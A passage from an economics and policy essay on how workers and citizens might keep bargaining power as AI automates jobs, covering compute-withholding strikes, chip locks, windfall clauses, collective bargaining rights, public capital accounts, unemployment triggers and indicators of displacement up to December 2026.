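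Citizens would also have to act together. In the strike above, those who keep leasing earn 13 per cent more while the strikers earn nothing, so each citizen does best by leasing while everyone else strikes. Unions face a similar problem. A co-operative could deal with it by letting a majority vote bind all its members' shares of compute. The other side would find it much easier to coordinate, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

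Strikers need an income to live on during a dispute. At a lease income of $195 a year, withholding compute would cost each person less than $4 a week, so almost anybody could afford to continue indefinitely. This advantage over a labour strike would disappear if compute became people's main source of income. A co-operative that had saved a tenth of its members' lease income for a year could then support them at their usual level for about five weeks. A basic income would help them hold out for longer, unless the government they were striking against could stop paying it.

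For a strike to work, users must also have no easy substitute for the withheld compute, and at present they have several. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, so a developer hit by a strike could try to outbid other users for it. Better software can also get more work out of the same chips. If software efficiency and the number of chips both doubled every year, users could make up for a 6 per cent cut in compute in about 16 days.

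Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows why a limited number of chips doesn't guarantee that compute will stay valuable. Song compares two cases in which technology keeps improving:

- Compute is a fixed input, but each chip produces more and more. Demand for the product is also fixed. Producers need fewer and fewer resources to meet it, so what they pay for compute falls towards zero even if nobody builds another chip.
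- Compute sets a hard limit on output, and users would buy more if they could. They bid against one another for the limited capacity, so its owners keep earning a rent.

In Song's simulations, the rent falls from 64 to almost nothing in the first case and rises from 446 to 607 in the second. The numbers are illustrative, but the distinction affects citizens' leverage, because users who already have as much AI output as they want can do without the compute that citizens withhold.

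Demand for compute still seems to be well ahead of supply, given the current rush to build data centres. But if electricity or land became the main constraint on AI, chips would sit idle even without a strike. An entitlement to part of a data centre's power supply might then give citizens more leverage than a key to its chips. It should also keep its value longer, since power stations take years to build and don't become obsolete as quickly as chips.

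### Objections to compute keys

Many people would probably sell their keys if they could, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers. The law could forbid permanent sales and limit leases to, say, a year. It would also have to forbid leases in which people give up their right to withhold their compute. For example, a user might pay 100 for compute that could stop at a week's notice and 110 for a guaranteed supply. Since one person's portion makes almost no difference to a strike, nearly everyone would take the 110, and almost nobody could strike. A ban on guaranteeing supply would still let people lease their compute for ordinary use, so the objection that people would sell has a fairly good answer.

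Weeks objects that people can spend cash on anything but can't pay rent with compute. They could lease their portion for cash, but then giving them cash directly might seem simpler. Song finds that people are at least as well off with cash as with goods of the same cost, unless there are effects on others, commitment problems or a paternalistic reason to restrict their choices. Compute keys are meant for those exceptions, mainly the first, because concentrated ownership poses a danger to everyone. Trammell and Ho compare this reasoning to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects gun owners' neighbours from oppression. This case for keys over cash is convincing only if the keys would give citizens leverage.

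Chips age quickly, so a scheme that gave people particular chips would soon leave them with a small part of total compute. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder, though that figure measures sales and older chips can remain useful for years. The obvious solution is to define the entitlement as a share of current capacity and keep adding new chips. But each year's purchase would need money or a legal requirement, and a government could weaken the keys by skipping it, much as Alaska's politicians cut the dividend without touching the fund.

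Companies might respond to the scheme by building their data centres abroad. If the government bought the citizens' share at the market price, builders would have less reason to leave. Growiec and colleagues suggest that sharing out capital could reduce the need for heavy capital taxes, which might otherwise drive owners to relocate. The government would still have to raise the money to buy the share.

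Foreign compute would weaken a strike even if no company moved. Suppose half the world's compute is in one country, and its citizens control 20 per cent of that half. If 30 per cent of them withhold their shares, the world's supply falls by only 3 per cent, and most users can rent from abroad over the internet. Few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could in principle require locks on every advanced chip, wherever buyers install it. This would need the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan and eventually China, whose chip industry is growing. Without such an agreement, the objection about foreign compute remains largely unanswered.

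A strike could also endanger people who depend on AI in hospitals, power grids or emergency services. Countries already regulate labour strikes in such services. Italy, for example, requires at least ten days' notice of strikes in essential services and a minimum level of service during them. A compute scheme could exempt similar uses and allow only pauses. The exemptions would need strict limits, or a government could declare almost every use of AI essential.

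Accidents and sabotage are harder to rule out. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. A flaw shared by every chip's lock could cause a similar failure. A hostile country could also lease citizens' chips and leave them idle. At the earlier price of $2 an hour, leasing the entire citizen-held fifth for a month would cost about $4.4 billion. Varied lock designs and limits on who may lease would reduce these risks.

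National security concerns also make a government less likely to tolerate a strike. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend partly on how many AI chips it has. In a crisis with a rival, a government would therefore have a strong reason to demand emergency control of the keys, and it might not give that control back.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keys because a government could take back wealth it had distributed. The most serious objection is that a government able to do that might also be able to override the keys. It could seize the authorisers' secret keys or arrest the people who organise strikes. The best reply is that this would be slower and more conspicuous than cancelling a payment. If many co-operatives had to approve each licence, officials would have to coerce dozens of organisations. Petrie's most ambitious goal is for the lock to resist even a state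 that possesses the chips.

These protections cover only chips that have the lock. A government could leave every existing key in place and let companies build new chips without locks. If compute doubled every year, a citizen-held share of 20 per cent would fall to 10 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. Citizens could strike as soon as the first unlocked chips appeared, while their share was still large. No chip design can solve this problem, so after that they would have to rely on elections and courts to enforce the requirement for locks on new chips, even though the keys were supposed to protect them if those institutions failed.

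## What has to be in place before workers are displaced

A promise to share the income from machines may not be worth much to people who expect to lose their leverage, because whoever makes it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Economists call this a commitment problem. Workers who can still strike therefore need to know which gains would last after strikes stop working.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote. In their model, the poor can sometimes threaten a revolution, and the elite can respond by promising to share its wealth. But once the threat passes, the elite could take the money back. Extending the vote is more believable because it gives the poor a say in later decisions. If the threat returns often enough, though, the elite has to keep its promises, so it can avoid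 giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested this might be why imperial Germany, with its well-organised socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

Strikes are a threat of the second kind, since workers can usually strike again next year. Automation could end that.

### When a promise becomes cheap to break

Suppose the firm in the wage example promises to pay 30 a day for each worker into a fund for people it may later dismiss. If it stops paying, its workers will strike until it starts again.

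| | No machine | Machine at 80 a day | Machine at 30 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a strike to the firm | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Firm's income if it keeps the promise | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Firm's income if it breaks the promise and workers strike | 0 | 20 | 70 |

With no machine, breaking the promise would save the firm 30 a day and cost it 40. With a machine that costs 30, breaking it would still save 30 but cost only 5. The firm gains by breaking the promise once the machine's cost falls below 80, when it still employs everybody. If the machine's cost starts at 100 and falls by 20 per cent a year, strikes protect the promise for only a year. The firm then keeps its workers for about six more years, until the machine costs less than 20.

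The workers could ask for the money up front instead, but a short-lived threat would win them little. Paying each worker 30 a day for 250 days a year, or 7,500 a year, would take a fund of 150,000 per worker at a return of 5 per cent. A year-long strike would cost the firm 10,000 per worker, so it would pay at most about that much to avoid one. Invested at 5 per cent, 10,000 yields 2 a day. Workers at a single firm would therefore need many years of successful bargaining, or assets that later became far more valuable. Otherwise they would have to win something through politics, where they can draw on more than one company's profits.

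### What can outlast the leverage

Transferring assets to workers now is safer for them than promising payments later, because an owner who regrets the deal would have to seize the assets rather than just stop paying. But governments can seize assets too, as Argentina did with pension accounts.

A constitutional rule is harder to reverse than an ordinary law. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any 13 states could block the adoption of a citizens' dividend or, once it was adopted, its repeal. The wording also matters, since Alaska's constitution protected the state's oil fund but left the dividend to politicians.

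Independent trustees could hold the assets and sue anyone who tried to divert them. The trustees would need long terms and funding that the government couldn't cut off. The AI company Anthropic has a broadly similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission and can choose some of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

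All of these arrangements depend on courts, and courts depend on people who carry out their orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He would also require such weapons to respond to court orders and legislation. The ban would preserve the restraint that comes from needing human police and soldiers, and it would be much easier to pass before an automated force exists than afterwards.

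### The windfall clause

AI companies could also sign a contract to share their profits before they know how large those profits will be. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that they commit to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only economically transformative breakthroughs in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm the technology had caused.

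Suppose a company pledges 1 per cent of any annual profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. If the company made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe about $171 billion, or a little over $20 for each person on Earth. If it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of ever making that much, the expected cost of that payment is about $1.7 billion. Companies may therefore agree to terms now that they would refuse once such profits looked likely.

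*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for cases where taxes can't capture a monopolist's windfall, and as a way for AI labs to show their commitment to the common good. But a voluntary pledge attracts the companies that least need one. It also pays nothing if profits stay below the first threshold. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each leading AI company earns $100 billion, but that threshold would be $672 billion.

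A company could also try to renegotiate a windfall clause. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when very large profits had become easier to imagine, the company removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. The nonprofit may have made a good trade, since it now has a valuable asset rather than a claim on profits that might never come. But the episode shows how readily the parties will rewrite a promise about distant profits. A windfall clause would be stronger if an outside trustee could sue to enforce it but could not agree to accept less.

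### The order in which measures have to start

| Measure | When it has to start | What it needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to bargain over machines, and early notice | While a strike still stops output | New labour law and organised workers | Three US states have notice rules; most bargaining rights are only proposals |
| Public funds, individual shares and locks on chips | Before the owners become too powerful to overrule | Money or donated shares, independent trustees and, for the locks, years of chip manufacturing | A small US scheme for children; larger plans are proposals |
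| Better unemployment insurance | When job losses rise | Working payment systems and rules written in advance | Older programmes exist; triggers tied to AI are proposals |
| An income for most adults | When many people can't earn a living | New taxes and a way to stop later governments cutting it | Proposals only |

### Bargaining rights and notice

Unions bargain best before the machines arrive, as Hyundai's workers tried to do, but US law only partly covers bargaining over automation. An employer must bargain over replacing its staff with contractors in some circumstances, but if it closes part of its business for economic reasons, it must bargain only over the effects, not the decision. Automation falls somewhere between these two cases.

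The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* points to protections against displacement and limits on surveillance that unions have already won, and calls for stronger bargaining rights through bills such as the PRO Act. That bill would bar employers from permanently replacing economic strikers. It passed the House of Representatives in 2020 and 2021 but never passed the Senate. As drafted, it concerns human replacements, so it wouldn't by itself settle whether an employer may automate a striker's job.

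In Britain, *Strike while AI is hot*, a report by the progressive think tank IPPR, recommends requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, or even negotiate with, their workforce before introducing it. IPPR also wants workers on company boards and a levy that pays into a personal "wallet" for each worker, to spend on union membership, training or legal help. The wallet is aimed partly at people with little influence in their own workplace. It would give them more support, but a freelance translator who used it to join a union still couldn't shut down a business by striking.

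Industry-wide rules could reach such people better. The law professor Cynthia Estlund proposes "sectoral co-regulation", in which states set standards industry by industry and workers have a formal role in writing or enforcing them. The Regulatory Review gives the example of California's Fast Food Council. The law that created it set a $20 minimum wage, and four of the council's nine voting members represent employees or their advocates. No covered chain can undercut the others by paying less than the minimum.

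A wage floor gives firms a reason to replace workers with machines that cost less than the floor. If a machine costs 30 a day and the industry's minimum wage is 40, the firm will run the machine. Industry bodies would then do more for workers by setting rules for how firms use machines, such as how many people must stay on a shift or what a displaced worker receives.

In the United States, federal labour law prevents states from regulating most private-sector bargaining. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommends that Congress lift this barrier for multi-employer bargaining over AI. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* supports sector-wide bargaining on the ground that high union membership isn't always enough. States already control bargaining for their own employees, so they could begin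 there. The Center for American Progress wants them to make AI a mandatory subject of that bargaining and to support strong strike rights.

A recent Canadian dispute suggests what early bargaining can achieve. The University of Toronto announced plans to save $20 million by not replacing departing staff, and more than 6,100 employees prepared to strike. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that the two sides reached a deal at the last moment. The deal added job protections and a letter of intent on AI covering employee data, human judgement in employment decisions, training, and monitoring of AI's effects on administrative work. The university gave no outright protection from chatbots or AI agents. As at Hyundai, the union got information and a place in the discussion, but the two sides left the question of outright protection to a later round of bargaining.

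Notice of layoffs comes too late to help workers much in bargaining. By the time a company announces that machines will replace a department, it has usually bought and tested them, so a strike would cost it little. Workers would gain more leverage from notice of the purchase.

### Assets before ownership hardens

In its June 2026 economic framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends capital accounts for every American, starting in the first stage of its plan, while unemployment is still about 5 per cent. The accounts would then extend to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could draw on them for retraining or relocation. Anthropic argues that the scheme must begin "before disruption is visible" because savings need time to compound, but concedes that the accounts alone can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

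Compounding is a fairly weak reason to hurry. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $1,630 after ten. A rise in the value of AI companies could matter much more. $10 billion buys 1 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, but only 0.1 per cent if the company's value rises tenfold. But share prices already reflect a great deal of expected growth, so a government that buys AI shares at market prices could lose money.

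The better reason to start early is political. Today the owners of AI companies need permits, electricity, chip exports and staff, so governments and employees can ask for something in return. After full automation, the owners might be able to refuse. The US children's accounts are a start, but as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, they can hold only index funds, not direct stakes in AI companies.

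A fund that receives donated shares avoids the risk of overpaying for them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had discussed its offer with White House officials for more than a year, and that the stake would be between 1 and 5 per cent. A transfer of that size would pay each person very little, but a later government could add to the fund once it existed.

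### Payments that can begin later

Unemployment insurance pays people when they lose their jobs, so it doesn't lose value by starting late. A large basic income could do harm if it came too soon. The Brookings researcher Molly Kinder asks who would police the streets or staff hospitals if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. According to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Kinder would rather slow the pace of displacement, for example by requiring companies that cut young workers to fund apprenticeships in office jobs.

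OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. Anthropic's framework attaches different measures to three levels of unemployment:

- **About 5 per cent:** capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them.
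- **About 10 per cent:** longer unemployment insurance, payments for people who have exhausted it, and rules that slow displacement at every firm. Anthropic wants these rules to be uniform because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others.
- **Above historical peaks:** lasting income support, possibly through a basic income or public wealth fund, with new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic names several candidates but does not yet endorse any.

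The last step is the weakest part of this plan. American unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and around 25 per cent in 1933, so the largest transfers would wait until perhaps a sixth or a quarter of the workforce had no job. By then, striking would give workers much less leverage. Anthropic's reason for starting capital accounts early applies at least as well to the taxes and funds it leaves until last. Congress could legislate for these now, to take effect when a trigger is met. It could still repeal the legislation, but that would require a public vote, while opponents could block a measure that hasn't passed just by delaying it.

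The unemployment rate can also understate job losses, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If a workforce of 100 has 5 people unemployed, and another 5 lose their jobs and give up looking, the rate rises only from 5 to about 5.3 per cent. Anthropic therefore recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share as well, though it keeps unemployment as the main trigger. Defining triggers by industry can exclude workers who need help. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares OpenAI's idea of help for "industry-specific displacement" with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US programme whose strict eligibility rules kept many workers out.

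Governments also need to have payment systems ready before workers are displaced. During the pandemic, many American states took months to implement emergency extensions of unemployment insurance and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The existing programme for extending benefits dates from 1970, and its triggers can come late and differ between states. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for strengthening the safety net now because doing so would help people who lose a job for any reason.

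### What governments had enacted by December 2026

Most of the new American law concerns information. On 30 September California's governor signed four bills on AI at work. One bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Two others restrict surveillance. The fourth requires employers to say in their layoff notices when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially responsible. It leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, and takes effect in July 2027.

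New York has asked a similar question on its layoff notices since 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no company cited AI in the first year. Connecticut law has also required layoff notices to include information about AI since October. A federal reporting bill has sponsors from both parties in both houses but has not passed.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state rules like these. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter criticising a December 2025 executive order for seeking to block state regulation of AI without offering a federal alternative. The signatories ask Congress to set a national minimum that states could exceed.

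Europe has gone further in regulating managers' use of AI. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by machine, and OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) describes newer rules on the same subject. These rules affect how employers use software to supervise or dismiss people, but an employer can comply with them and still automate the job. South Korea's new bargaining law comes closer to giving workers a say in whether their jobs are automated.

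Amodei has asked governments for better data, incentives to keep people in work and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. OpenAI has asked for a public wealth fund, a tax system that relies more on taxing capital, and portable benefits. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share". These statements make it harder for the companies to oppose a tax later, but they don't commit anyone to a particular sum. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act and opposed a California bill similar to measures Altman had called for. Voters would be wise to judge the companies by the bills they support.

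### Countries that own little compute

Many countries could lose jobs to AI without having any AI companies to tax. The Philippines, for instance, has well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If an American bank replaced its Filipino agents with software, most of the savings would appear in the United States, where those agents can't vote. Only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites.

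Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and coordinate economic support, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs. The plan might help a poorer member get access to AI and better medicines, but it gives that country no claim on another member's AI profits. The coalition would also deny chips to adversaries, so people in those countries would benefit less from AI.

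A windfall clause could send money across borders, because its purpose is to benefit humanity, but poorer countries would be unwise to depend on it. They can tax AI services where the customer lives and, if they have savings, buy shares early. Some also have land, minerals or cheap power that data-centre builders want. Their governments could ask for a permanent share of a site's capacity, instead of a single fee, while they can still refuse the builder.

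International coordination matters most for rules that slow automation, because a country that limits it alone may lose the work to competitors abroad. Unemployment insurance and advance-notice rules cost companies much less, so a government can adopt them without waiting for others.

### The case for waiting

Displacement might be slow. R Street Institute's *New Technology, Same Anxieties* places today's fears in a long history of worries about machines and jobs. People who work closely with AI have been unsure too. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei's emphasis shifted over time. In January Amodei warned of a general substitute for human labour. In May Amodei argued that automating 90 per cent of a job could make people ten times as productive at the rest, and in June that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

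Rules written early can also turn out to be poorly suited to the problem. Amodei made this argument about AI safety laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, and favoured starting with disclosure. Employment policy has a similar difficulty. Tax credits for keeping staff would be sensible in a temporary shock, but they can prop up unproductive firms. Anthropic warns that some short-term measures would make income depend more on jobs when a society might need it to depend on them less. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's dismissal and layoff-notice laws because of compliance costs and possible penalties, and a heavier burden could encourage companies to hire elsewhere.

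Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to pass policies that would help workers today. This is persuasive for measures that would help whether or not workers are displaced, such as faster unemployment payments. It applies less well to a large transfer of shares, which might discourage investment to address a displacement that never happens.

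The commitment problem helps separate measures needed before displacement from those that can wait. Suppose an early measure wastes 1 unit if displacement never comes, and people lose 20 units if displacement comes when it is too late to win the measure. Acting early is then worthwhile if the chance of displacement is above about 5 per cent. But if people could still win the measure later, they would lose much less by waiting. The case for waiting is therefore good for most income support and for detailed rules about particular technologies, but poor for bargaining rights and for at least a small public stake that a later government could enlarge.

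### Signs that would justify acting

| Indicator | Latest reading | What would be more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| US labour share, businesses outside farming | 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low | A further fall while unemployment stays low |
| Hiring in jobs exposed to AI | Weaker employment growth for entry-level US workers | The same weakness among experienced workers |
| US job cuts that employers attribute to AI | 142,393 from January to November 2026 | A matching rise in total layoffs |
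| Strikes | Still costly at Hyundai, and a threatened one won large bonuses at Samsung | Output that holds up while most staff are out |

The labour share began falling long before modern AI, so its level alone is weak evidence of AI's effect. The evidence on hiring is more specific. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and the end of a technology hiring boom may account for some of that fall, though the researchers found a similar pattern after excluding technology companies.

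The count of AI job cuts comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as Giella reports. It has risen to 2.6 times the 54,694 recorded at the same point in 2025 and now makes up 21 per cent of all announced cuts. Consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI. But American employers have laid off or discharged around 1.7 million people a month in recent years, so the AI total is less than 1 per cent of all layoffs and discharges. Companies may also give different reasons to different audiences. Investors like to hear that AI is saving money, while a state labour department can ask awkward questions, which may be why New York's forms show no AI layoffs.

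Strike outcomes are the most direct evidence of bargaining power, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics records only how many workers join a large stoppage and how many days of work they miss, not how much the employer produced without them. Output figures would show whether machines were making strikes less costly to employers, years before mass unemployment did. They would still come too late for the workers in the first strikes that failed, so the terms that unions win on new technology are worth following too.
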